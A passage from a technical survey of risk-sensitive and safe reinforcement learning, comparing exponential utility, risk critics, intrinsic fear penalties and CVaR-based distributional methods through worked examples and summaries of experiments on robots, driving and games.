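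They prove that Q-learning with this kind of update converges when the numbers of states, actions and random reward outcomes are finite and the discount factor is below 1. This is an advantage over variance, for which finding the best policy can be infeasible even with a perfect model. But the proof only covers the values reached after the learner has tried the actions many times, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

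They fitted the risk-sensitive learner to the choices of human subjects in a sequential investment task, and it explained those choices significantly better than a risk-neutral learner did. The risk-sensitive errors also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing reward. These results are evidence about how people respond to risk, but they do not show how much damage the update prevents in a machine.

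### Averaging an exponential of the return

Exponential utility is a measure of the whole return, as is the worst-case criterion behind minimax Q-learning. As described earlier, the learner maximises

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θR)]

which for small θ is approximately E[R] − (θ/2) Var(R). The exponential makes very low returns dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward.

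The four example routes from the discussion of risk measures show how the updates differ. The short, lucky and rare-disaster routes have the same mean and variance, but the rare-disaster route loses 406 on one trip in a thousand.

| Update | Short | Lucky | Rare disaster | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Minimax Q-learning | −50 | 4 | −406 | 6 |
| β-pessimistic, any β | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
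| Weighted errors, κ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Weighted errors, κ = 0.9 | −20 | 4.2 | −0.3 | 6 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | −20.5 | 4.5 | −337 | 6 |

Weighted errors at κ = 0.9 and exponential utility at θ = 0.1 give the short route almost the same value, but their values for the rare-disaster route differ by more than 300 points. Weighting the errors multiplies the odds of a disaster by the same factor however large the disaster is, so a one-in-a-thousand event still counts as fairly rare. With exponential utility, the factor grows as the outcome gets worse. At κ = 0.5, a learner using weighted errors avoids the short route but still prefers the rare-disaster route, valued at 6.2, to the long one, valued at 6. Weighted errors with a moderate κ are therefore a poor choice if the main concern is rare and very large losses.

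García and Fernández object that exponential methods identify risk with the variance of the return. This is fair for small θ, where the approximation holds, but not at θ = 0.1, where three routes with the same variance get values of −20.5, 4.5 and −337. García and Fernández also cite proofs from 2012 that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to preparing for the worst case among a set of altered models of the environment, which is a better description for larger values of θ.

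Signs and constants vary between papers, so copying a formula is risky. García and Fernández define a positive parameter as risk-averse but, a few lines later, give an exponential formula in which a negative one is risk-averse. Shen and colleagues omit the factor ½ in front of the variance. A designer can check an implementation on a case like the short route, whose value at θ = 0.1 should be −20.5.

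### Why exponential utility is hard to learn

Discounting is one source of difficulty because it makes the learner less cautious about later events. A loss of 50 that comes t steps from now enters the return as 50γᵗ, and the exponential produces less caution when the amounts at stake are smaller. In effect, the risk setting falls from θ to θγᵗ. Suppose θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the robot has to wait t steps before it chooses a route. Its best plan is to take the long route if the choice comes at step 22 or earlier, and the short route if it comes later. The routes are the same at every step, so the best policy depends on time as well as on the state.

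An ordinary table of action values has no entry for time. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, explain that finding the best value at θ requires the best value at γθ, which requires the one at γ²θ, and so on. Jaquette proved in 1976 that there is a best policy that stops changing after a finite number of steps, but that number depends on features of the task that the designer usually doesn't know. With a model of the environment, one can choose a cut-off, follow the risk-neutral policy after it and calculate backwards from there, but this ignores the risk aversion that remains at the cut-off.

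The logarithm causes a separate problem. Q-learning works because the average of many sampled targets is the value being learned. Exponential utility needs the logarithm of an average, and a learner that takes the logarithm of each sample before averaging gets a different value. On a single trip, −(1/θ) log e^(−θR) is R, so averaging over many trips gives the risk-neutral value of 7.

A learner can avoid this by storing the exponential and taking the logarithm only at the end. On the short route at θ = 0.1, a good trip is stored as e⁻¹, or 0.37, and a damaging trip as e⁵, or 148. Their average is 7.77, which converts to −20.5. Any model-free learner can estimate that average from samples. But the stored numbers quickly become unmanageable as θ grows. At θ = 1, a damaging trip is stored as e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and a good one as 0.00005.

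These difficulties kept exponential utility out of model-free learning for a long time. García and Fernández name Borkar's work of 2001 and 2002 as the notable exception. Borkar derived a version of Q-learning for tasks that go on indefinitely without discounting, so the risk setting stays the same throughout. With costs c in place of rewards, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[e^(θc) min Q(s′, a′)/Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s, a)]

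The table holds exponentials, so the new cost multiplies the value of the next state instead of adding to it. In an endless task, these products would grow or shrink without limit. Dividing by one fixed reference entry, Q(s₀, a₀), keeps them in range. In 2008, Basu and colleagues extended this work to approximations suited to larger problems.

### Discounted problems

Thoppe and colleagues bring exponential utility to discounted tasks by using a criterion that Porteus proposed in 1975. It keeps θ fixed at every step:

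Q(s, a) = r − (1/θ) log E[e^(−θγ max Q(s′, a′))]

Here the expectation is over the next state s′. Under this criterion, the robot would take the long route no matter how late it made the choice, so the table does not need an entry for time.

One of the two algorithms keeps two tables. The first tracks the average exponential and changes quickly, while the second holds the action values and moves slowly towards the logarithm of the first. The other algorithm stores only exponentials and takes the logarithm at the end. It needs less computation because each update changes one entry instead of a whole table, and it requires only one sequence of step sizes.

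They prove that both algorithms converge with probability 1 when learning from a continuous run of experience. They also prove that the error of the algorithm with two tables can shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples, if the state and action of each sample are independent of the previous ones. For the other algorithm, which uses fewer resources, they prove a similar speed only in a simplified version with a single number to learn.

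A small example shows how cautious the new criterion makes the learner. In the ordinary state, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a bad state, where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the bad state is worth −100. A risk-neutral learner values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risk. With θ ≈ 0.11, the new criterion values the risky action at −47.59 and the safe one at 0, so the learner takes the safe action and gives up a reward of 1 per step.

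The example also shows a limit of the convergence guarantee, because the proofs assume that the learner can keep returning to every state, and here it cannot leave the bad state. Someone would have to reset it after each failure. That is easy in a simulator, but the repeated failures would damage a real machine.

The new criterion also differs slightly from direct exponential utility. Thoppe and colleagues show that it never assigns a higher value to a stationary policy (one that stays the same over time) than direct exponential utility does, so it is conservative. But the policy it selects may not be the best under direct exponential utility, even among stationary policies. The gap between the two optimal values shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, provided rewards are never negative and every episode is sure to end. A designer who penalises crashes with negative rewards therefore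 cannot rely on that result.

They describe their algorithms as the first of the Q-learning type for Porteus's criterion, but the family of updates from Shen and colleagues already includes a similar one. If u(δ) = 1 − e^(−θδ), the average of u(δ) is zero exactly when Porteus's equation holds, so this update has the same target values and doesn't need a second table. A single crash can still badly distort the value estimates, because at θ = 0.1 an error of −57 becomes about −298 before the step size reduces it.

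### Larger problems and numerical failure

Tables are impractical when the state consists of continuous measurements, so learners use neural networks instead. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) examines how exponential values behave in that setting. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values.

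They first trained a critic to store the exponential directly, on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They tried two risk-averse settings (θ = 0.1 and 1) and two risk-seeking settings of matching strength, and only one of the four produced a good policy. Under the risk-averse settings, the stored values and the training signal were almost zero. For example, a return of 100 at θ = 1 becomes about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Under the risk-seeking settings, both became enormous.

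Their remedy, rsEAC, has the network store the logarithm of the exponential value. The training signal still contains a difference of exponentials, which they split into a factor between −1 and 1 and another that can explode. They rescale and clip the second factor. With these changes, the agent learned the best policy in all four settings. The pole-balancing task is a good test of numerical stability, but it reveals little about caution because it is deterministic and has no risk to avoid.

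They also tested learners that used a table instead of a network in a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −10 and ends the episode, and the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2. After 50,000 episodes, risk-averse learners took longer paths away from the cliff, while risk-seeking ones walked along its edge. At θ = 10, the estimates grew uncontrollably and the learner could not reach the goal.

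Granados and Pacheco attribute this failure to numerical problems, but extreme caution may also have contributed. At θ = 10 the criterion is close to the worst-case (minimax) criterion, and Gaskett's minimax learner also failed to reach its goal in a random cliff grid. More precise arithmetic would fix the numerical problems but would not make the learner less cautious.

The main tests of rsEAC used simulated robots. In a pendulum task, the researchers added random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to the reward whenever the cart was to the right of a certain point. Over five runs, the risk-averse version stayed out of the noisy region, the risk-seeking version preferred it, and both earned high returns. An earlier exponential actor-critic method, R-AC, earned low returns and showed no clear response to risk.

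Three harder tasks (a swimmer, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker) had similar regions with noise of standard deviation 7 or 10. Over ten runs of each, rsEAC beat R-AC on every task. On the swimmer and the runner, rsEAC did about as well as a method that penalises reward volatility, and on the walker it did better.

The noise in these regions is symmetrical and averages zero, so a robot that enters one is as likely to gain as to lose. The experiments therefore show that rsEAC can avoid variability while earning high returns, but they don't test its response to rare, severe damage, where exponential utility differs most from a variance penalty. Granados and Pacheco caution that their fixes may not stabilise every task and that the risk setting needs tuning for each one.

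### Exponential learning without a penalty for damage

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) applies Borkar's update to the chance of never entering an unsafe state. If a policy stays safe with probability d at each step, the chance of surviving n steps is dⁿ, or e^(n log d). This is an exponential of a sum, the form Borkar's algorithm was designed for. For the robot, the log of the survival probability per trip is log 0.95, or about −0.05, if it always takes the short route, and 0 if it always takes the long one. The long route is therefore preferred whatever the rewards are, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or risk setting.

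Their system has two controllers. A regular controller picks an action u to keep the average cost of the task low, and an emergency controller picks an action v to keep the system safe. Only the emergency values use the survival criterion:

Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + η[I × max min Q(s′, u′, v′)/Q(s₀, u₀, v₀) − Q(s, u, v)]

The indicator I is 1 if the next state is safe and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over emergency actions and the minimum is over regular ones, so the emergency controller is trained against the regular controller's least helpful action. The regular controller learns more slowly, and its update gives more weight to next states from which the system is likely to remain safe.

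They prove that the emergency values converge. If some emergency action can always prevent an unsafe step, the policy based on the final values stays safe forever with probability 1. They note that the guarantee does not cover exploration or a policy taken from training that stopped early.

They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal, and on a simplified car-driving task with 169 safe states. In both, the emergency controller chose between two modes. "Normal" carries out the regular controller's move even if it leads into a hazard. "Shield" blocks such moves, and in the grid it also lowers the chance of moving in the intended direction from 0.7 to 0.6. They trained each method for 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 on the driving task, with 100 random seeds.

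The final policies had no chance of entering an unsafe state within the 60 decisions of each test, and they had a substantial chance of reaching the goal. The two competing methods, which build safety constraints into a discounted objective, reached the goal less often and frequently entered unsafe states.

The zero violations are less impressive than they look, because Shield is safe by construction and the learner only had to learn to keep it on. Real systems rarely have such a mode. The driving task also breaks one of the proof's assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, because some of its safe states cannot be reached from others. The tests counted violations only with exploration switched off, so they do not show how many unsafe states the learner entered before it learned to avoid them.

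## Penalising a learned probability of damage

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar train one controller for safety and use another for reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) used a single learner for both. It learns the expected return and the probability of reaching an error state separately, then weighs them against each other when it picks an action.

### Learning the probability of an error

As noted earlier, the probability of an error is the expected sum of a signal that is 1 when an error occurs and 0 otherwise. With that signal as a cost c and no discounting, the temporal-difference update is

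ρ(s, a) ← ρ(s, a) + η[c + ρ(s′, a′) − ρ(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action the learner currently prefers in s′, and ρ(s′, a′) is 0 once the episode is over. A learned function like this is called a risk critic. For the short route, its estimate approaches 0.05 and then keeps fluctuating around that value because the step size is fixed. At η = 0.1, one damaging trip raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.145, and about ten trips without damage bring it back.

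Discounting the cost makes the risk estimate too low. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is certain to crash in ten steps has a discounted risk of only 0.35. Later risk critics still often discount, including those in *Recovery RL* (2020) and *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which both use the critic to block actions. In *Learning to be Safe*, the discount limits how far back a failure affects the estimates.

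### Weighing the return against the risk

The learner prefers the action with the highest weighted sum

ξQ(s, a) − ρ(s, a)

At ξ = 0 only the risk counts, and the return gets more weight as ξ grows. For ξ > 0, dividing ξQ − ρ by ξ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives Q − pρ, where p = 1/ξ is the penalty for damage in units of reward.

If the robot's reward no longer includes damage, a damaging trip has a return of 0 instead of −50. The short route then has a mean return of 9.5 and a weighted value of 9.5 − 0.05p, while the long route still has a value of 6. The switching point, where the preferred action changes from the risky one to the safe one, is p = 70.

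Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm finds the weight by a search, so the designer only supplies a limit d on the probability of an error:

1. Set ξ to 0 and learn until the greedy policy is stable. This gives roughly the lowest risk the learner can achieve, and shows whether the limit is realistic.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount and continue learning from the current estimates.
3. Stop when the risk from any starting state of interest passes d, and go back to a policy within the limit.

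With d = 0.02, the robot starts on the long route and switches to the short one when ξ passes 1/70, or about 0.014. The switch raises the risk from 0 to 0.05, which exceeds d, so the search ends and the robot keeps the long route. With d = 0.1, the short route is acceptable at any weight.

No weight gives a result between those of the two routes. A robot that took the short route on a random 40% of trips would have a risk of exactly 0.02 and an average return of 7.4, compared with 6 for the long route alone. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies under such a limit are generally random, but they considered only deterministic ones, for efficiency and because their behaviour is easier to predict.

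### What a fixed penalty leaves open

If the return and the risk have the same discount factor, the weighted sum leads to the same policies as ordinary Q-learning with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The second table is useful because it records the probability itself, which the value alone doesn't show. With a penalty of 100, ordinary Q-learning gives the short route a value of 4.5, the same as it would give a route that always returns 4.5 and never causes damage.

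A fixed penalty doesn't cap the risk either, because a rise in ordinary reward can outweigh it, as in the first example. If the short route's ordinary reward rose from 10 to 20, a robot with p = 100 would take that route, but a search with d = 0.02 would still end on the long route.

Some researchers calculate how large the penalty has to be. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, want every trajectory that ends in a violation to score below every safe one. They assume that once a car is on an unsafe course, a violation follows within H steps. Leaving out a term specific to their method, the penalty must exceed

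(r_max − r_min)/(γᴴ(1 − γ)) − r_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is about 10.6.

Such a penalty ranks trajectories correctly once their outcomes are known, but a learner has to choose before then. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of an immediate violation and otherwise earns 1 at every step, while another is perfectly safe and earns 0.9 at every step. The risky plan is worth about 94.5 and the safe plan 90, so the learner chooses the risky one even though the penalty meets the condition.

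### The feed-tank experiment

Geibel and Wysotzki's main test was the feed tank described earlier. The tank level starts at 0.4. At each of the 16 steps, it changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2. The controller chooses among 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05.

They trained two kinds of neural-network controller. One observed the time and the tank level. The other observed only the time and its own past actions, so it learned a fixed schedule of outflows. They compared both with a schedule that Li, Wendt and colleagues had calculated in 2002, using a method that requires a linear system and normally distributed inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, where lower is better. The results for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000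 test runs for each policy.

| Controller | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that observed the level did best under both limits, but it had information that neither schedule could use. Comparing the two schedules is fairer, and the learned one did better at the looser limit but worse at the stricter one. The learning method's advantage is that it needs no equations for the tank and no assumption about the distribution of the inflows.

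Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighted errors on the tank. Changing κ made no real difference, because a constant outflow at the ideal rate never produces an outcome that is worse than expected for the method to weight.

In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk the learner reached was 0.062, so a designer who wanted a limit of 0.05 would have found in the first stage of the search that the learner could not meet it. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that more measurements, such as the inflow rates, would lower this risk.

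In practice, risk and return fluctuated from one weight to the next, so choosing the policy with the highest return among those within the risk limit worked better than taking the largest acceptable weight.

They call the algorithm heuristic, and their guarantees are narrow. For a fixed weight and a finite number of states, learning converges if the return and the risk have the same discount factor. If neither is discounted, as in the tank task, convergence requires a further condition, which holds if every policy is certain to end the episode. If only the return is discounted, the learner may oscillate between policies. In preliminary experiments it moved between sensible ones, but whether it converges in general remained open. Discounting the risk too prevents the oscillation but underestimates the risk. They suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to check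 whether the policy stays within the limit. With neural networks, learning can diverge, and the designer can only measure the policy's risk after training.

### How much damage the estimate costs

If damage is rare, the relative error of its estimated probability is about one over the square root of the number of damaging trips. Reducing the error to about 20% therefore takes around 25 damaging trips, however small the probability. That requires about 500 trips on the short route and about 25,000 on a route that causes damage once in a thousand trips.

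García and Fernández adapted the weighted sum to continuous actions and compared it with their own method, which adds noise to a safe controller. On a pole-balancing task, the learner needed about 6,000 of the 12,000 episodes to learn the risk. After that, at ξ = 0, it failed less often but balanced the pole poorly. On a parking task, the learner with the highest weight, ξ = 1, earned more reward than those with lower weights but kept hitting the wall. On the helicopter task, every weight they tried led to more crashes and less reward than their own method at its high-noise setting.

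García and Fernández gave these learners an advantage by starting them with a safe policy. But they used three fixed weights per task and did not search for a weight that met a limit, so the results are stronger evidence against the weighted sum than against the full algorithm. In their survey, they conclude that no learner can completely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment without some outside knowledge.

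### Forgetting rare disasters

A neural network can lose its estimate for a disastrous action without trying the action again, because it uses the same parameters for all states. As the policy improves, disasters make up a shrinking share of the training data, and updates for ordinary states gradually overwrite what the network had learned about the disasters. A learner that uses a table avoids this because it keeps its estimate for an action until it tries that action again.

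Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) observed this in the video game Pong in *Trial without Error*. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, and penalised it by more than the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

To find the cause, they blocked an agent's catastrophic actions and counted how often it attempted one. During normal training it made 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate rose to 0.079 when they removed the randomness from its choice of actions. It fell to 0.003 when they stopped the learning while the randomness remained, and to 0 when they removed both. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued.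 Continued learning was therefore the problem, and a larger penalty would not have solved it.

Many learners store past experience in a buffer and train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. This delays forgetting only while the buffer still contains disasters. A learned risk estimate can be forgotten in the same way if a network stores it, because a successful learner stops making the errors that keep the estimate up to date.

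### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) addresses forgetting by keeping the memory of disasters in a separate buffer and network. The learner is a deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and experience replay. The separate network, called the fear model F, classifies states by whether a catastrophe is near.

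Whenever a catastrophe happens, the states in the last few steps before it go into a danger buffer. The number of steps is the fear radius. All other states go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from both, and because catastrophes are infrequent, the danger buffer can keep every example. The Q-learning target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues increased λ gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

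Lipton and colleagues describe F as a probability, but the equal sampling inflates its value. Suppose one state in a hundred belongs in the danger buffer. An accurate classifier trained on equal numbers of danger and safe states would score a state at 0.5 when only 1% of visits to it lead to catastrophe. The score can rank states by danger, but a designer can't compare it with a limit such as d. The penalty also applies at every step near danger, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's learner counts each error once.

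Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost to this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy without the penalty is in the danger zone for at most a fraction ε of the time, then the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε of average reward per step. This is because the penalty lowers the first policy's score by at most λε, the second policy scores at least as well under the penalty, and removing the penalty can only raise the second policy's score. They also proved that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the model gets more examples.

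With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value used in one task, the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.025, because the possible loss is as large as the highest possible reward. The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes.

They tested the method on two simple tasks and three Atari games. In Adventure Seeker, which they designed to cause forgetting, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. The plain network first learned a good policy, but later always moved towards the edge.

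| Task | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | No deaths after the first 14 runs |
| Pole-balancing | 20 | Far better than the plain network |
| Seaquest | 5 | More reward, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | 5 | More reward, fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | 5 | Rapid learning, while the plain network earned nothing |

Results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius on the pole-balancing task, some runs went well for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. The radius should therefore be longer than the time the system needs to recover.

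Lipton and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting more simply, by replaying catastrophic states more often. This did no better than the plain network, and they concluded that the learner needs the wider danger zone. In Seaquest, the penalised agent earned more reward but was not clearly safer. They suspect that it found a way to trade lives for points.

### Later versions of fear

A penalty for being near danger can shorten an agent's survival if dying ends the penalty. *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a simulated street where the agent dies if it leaves the sidewalk but gets no reward or penalty for dying. A standard learner survived for 117 steps on average. With a continuous fear penalty from an earlier method, the average fell to 44 steps, because the agent could reduce its total penalty by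 dying sooner.

Their own method applies the penalty only when a classifier is confident enough that the agent's recent observations resemble a recorded failure. At a threshold of 0.6, survival rose to 142 steps. At 0.95, with the fear penalty as the only reward, one or two of the five runs failed badly. The same approach did not help in a car-racing task. Penalising closeness to the edge of the track left survival below the standard learner's 33 steps at every threshold.

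The classifier was trained on 26 short recordings of another agent's failures, so the learner did not have to die to find out what to avoid. It builds on *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, 2025), which also used a network with an external memory to discourage the agent from approaching fatal states.

*Brain-SAD* (2026) describes an earlier driving method, FNI-RL, in which the driver maximises reward under a limit on its total fear while an adversary tries to increase that fear. Hu and colleagues define fear as a weighted average of the predicted probability of a violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. During training, the penalty weight rises when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below, so the designer doesn't have to search for a suitable weight.

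The uncertainty term partly solves the problem of learning from damage, because it can be high in an unfamiliar situation even if the car has never crashed there. But including this term means that a limit on fear is not a limit on the probability of a crash. The method also needs a predictive model of the environment, so it is not model-free.

Hu and colleagues tested their method on 100 driving scenarios that they kept out of training and made more dangerous by changing how the other vehicles behaved. It collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for FNI-RL and 43.8% for a standard learner, and drove only slightly slower. The fear penalty accounts for only part of the improvement, because an expert policy also took control during training whenever fear was too high, and the learner imitated the expert.

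### Learning from earlier failures

If someone has already recorded failures, the learner can start with an estimate of the risk. *Recovery RL* trains its risk critic on such data before the learner begins its task. *Learning to be Safe* uses a separate pre-training phase and points out that this phase must include unsafe actions. The damage still has to happen, but the designer can choose the conditions, for instance by using a simulator or cheap objects.

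In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried this on a real robot arm, with tasks such as pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. They recorded demonstrations of the task, of failures and of recoveries from dangerous positions. They used the task and failure demonstrations to train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead, and the recovery demonstrations to train a policy that takes over when the predicted risk is too high. While the arm practised its tasks, it had 73.1% fewer failures that needed human help, and its performance was 11.3% better on average.

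Since the recovery policy also intervened, these figures don't show how much the risk estimate contributed by itself. Li and colleagues also keep the predictor fixed while the arm practises. If the demonstrations leave out some kind of failure, the predictor can't learn about it from the arm's own accidents.

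## Learning the return distribution and acting on its worst part

A distributional learner estimates how likely each possible return is, so its estimates cover the severity of damage as well as its likelihood, whereas a risk critic estimates only the likelihood. For each action, the distributional learner keeps a set of numbers describing the bad, ordinary and good outcomes. It can then rank actions by CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

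### Learning quantiles

A common way to describe a distribution is by its quantiles. The learner keeps N estimates for each action, at evenly spaced levels u. With N = 20, the levels are 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. After each trip, the learner adjusts every estimate:

q_u ← q_u + η(u − I)

Here I is 1 if the target is below q_u and 0 otherwise. If the robot makes one choice per episode, the target is the return itself. In longer tasks, the target is the reward plus one of the next action's discounted estimates, and the learner repeats the comparison for each of them.

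A target above the estimate raises it by ηu, and a target below it lowers it by η(1 − u). The estimate stops drifting when a fraction u of the targets fall below it, so it settles at the u-quantile.

Suppose η = 1 and all twenty estimates for the short route start at 0. At the lowest level, a good trip raises the estimate by 0.025 and a damaging trip lowers it by 0.975. The average change per trip is

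0.95 × 0.025 − 0.05 × 0.975 = −0.025

so the estimate drifts down to −50. At the next level, 0.075, the same calculation gives +0.025, and the estimate drifts up to 10. The other eighteen also settle at 10. The average of all twenty is then 7, the route's mean return. The average of the lowest two is −20, its CVaR at α = 0.1, and the lowest one is its CVaR at α = 0.05.

One damaging trip lowers an estimate by the same amount, less than η, whether the robot loses 50 points or 5,000. This makes the estimates steadier than an ordinary action value, which fell from 8.8 to 2.9 after one damaging trip in the first example, but it also makes them slow to learn. The lowest estimate takes about 2,000 trips to reach −50, and about 100 of those trips damage the robot. With η = 10, it takes a tenth as many trips, but each damaging trip lowers the estimate by almost 10 points.

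A learner with too few quantiles can miss the damage completely. With N = 5, the lowest quantile level is 0.1, so all five estimates for the short route settle at 10 and the route looks safe. With N = 50, the lowest level is 0.01, which is low enough to capture the damage on the short route but not on the rare-disaster route, where one trip in a thousand loses 406 points. All fifty estimates for that route settle at 7.41, so the learner prefers it to the long route at every α. The learner needs more than 500 quantiles before any estimate reflects the disaster.

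### Ranking actions by their quantiles

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replace the action value with a weighted sum of the mean and a measure of the tail, such as CVaR:

U(s, a) = m × mean + (1 − m) × CVaR

At α = 0.1, the short route scores 27m − 20, which is higher than the long route's 6 only if m is greater than 0.963. Giving the tail 4% of the weight is therefore enough to make the robot choose the long route.

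The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. The learner uses U to choose both its own actions and the next action in the target, and it still explores with an ε-greedy policy. Théate and Ernst ultimately want to maximise the mean return while keeping the chance of falling below some minimum return under a limit. They acknowledge that maximising U is not exactly equivalent to this.

The weighted sum belongs to a larger family called spectral risk measures. These are weighted averages of all the quantiles:

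∫₀¹ φ(u) q_u du

The weights φ(u) add up to 1 and never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR has a weight of 1/α up to level α and zero above it. Other weightings decrease smoothly, for example exponentially, so good outcomes still count a little.

### Caution at each step and caution overall

Suppose the robot takes the short route twice in one episode, and damage no longer ends the episode. The total return is 20 with probability 0.9025, −40 with probability 0.095 and −100 with probability 0.0025. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes consists of all those with two damaging trips and half of those with one:

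CVaR = [0.0025 × (−100) + 0.0475 × (−40)] / 0.05 = −43

A step-by-step calculation starts with the second trip, which has a CVaR of −50. It adds this to the return of the first trip, giving −40 or −100, and takes the CVaR again, which gives −100. The calculation assumes the worst 5% on both trips, although damage on both happens in only one episode in 400.

At α = 0.1, both methods give −40, but this is a coincidence. With ten trips they are far apart at both settings:

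| Trips | α | CVaR applied at each step | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | −100 | −43 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −40 | −40 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −500 | −35 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −200 | −19 |

A total of −500 requires damage on all ten trips, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. The CVaR of the total improves with more trips because the good trips increasingly make up for the bad ones. If a designer picks α for the whole episode but the algorithm applies it at every step, the learner will be far more cautious than intended.

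Most quantile learners instead estimate the ordinary distribution of the remaining return and, in each state, choose the action with the best CVaR. This avoids the exaggerated −100, but the choice ignores what has already happened in the episode.

Suppose the robot has to take the short route on its first trip and can choose on the second, with α = 0.1. The CVaR of the second trip alone is −20 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the learner always takes the long route on the second trip. The total return is then 16 in 95% of episodes and −44 in the rest, for a CVaR of −14. Taking the long route after a good first trip and the short route after a damaging one is better, with a CVaR of −13.5. An episode with damage on the first trip is already in the worst 10%, so the second trip affects the CVaR only through its average return, which is 7 for the short route and 6 for the long one.

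The gain is small here, and maximising the CVaR of the total return can make a robot take more risks after an accident, which a designer may not want. If each accident matters separately, the total is the wrong quantity to protect, and Majumdar and Pavone's advice to apply the risk measure afresh at each step makes more sense.

### Optimising the whole return

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, give a method for any spectral risk measure of the whole return. It is easiest to follow for CVaR, which can also be written as

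CVaR_α(R) = max over b of {b − (1/α) E[max(b − R, 0)]}

The best threshold b is the α-quantile of the return. Once b is fixed, the learner maximises an ordinary average in which each point of shortfall below b subtracts 1/α points and returns above b add nothing. The learner alternates between setting b from its current estimate of the return distribution at the start of the episode and improving the policy for that b. To measure the shortfall, it adds the reward collected so far and the current discount to the state.

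In the example, always taking the long route on the second trip gives b = 16. After a good first trip, the long route leaves no shortfall, while the short route has a 5% chance of a 56-point shortfall. After a damaging first trip, the shortfall is 60 points on the long route and averages 59 on the short route. The robot therefore switches to the short route only after a damaging first trip, which raises the CVaR from −14 to −13.5.

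Moghimi and Ku prove that, with exact updates, the risk-adjusted value never falls from one round to the next and converges, but the policy it reaches may not be the best one. If the robot starts with a plan that always takes the short route, b is 20. For that threshold, the short route has the smaller average shortfall after either outcome, so the robot keeps the plan and its CVaR stays at −40. Some randomness in the policy solves this. If the robot takes the long route even 1% of the time after a good first trip, b drops to 16 and the procedure finds the best plan.

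### How much the correction helps

In the 2026 journal version, Moghimi and Ku tested the method on trading, HIV treatment and simulated robots. They trained each method with five random seeds, using 50 quantiles, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

In the cleanest comparison, Moghimi and Ku trained two versions of the same algorithm on a simulated trading task, both with exponentially decreasing weights. One version applied the risk measure to the whole return and the other applied it at each step. The stepwise version learned more conservative policies and earned a lower average return when risk aversion was high.

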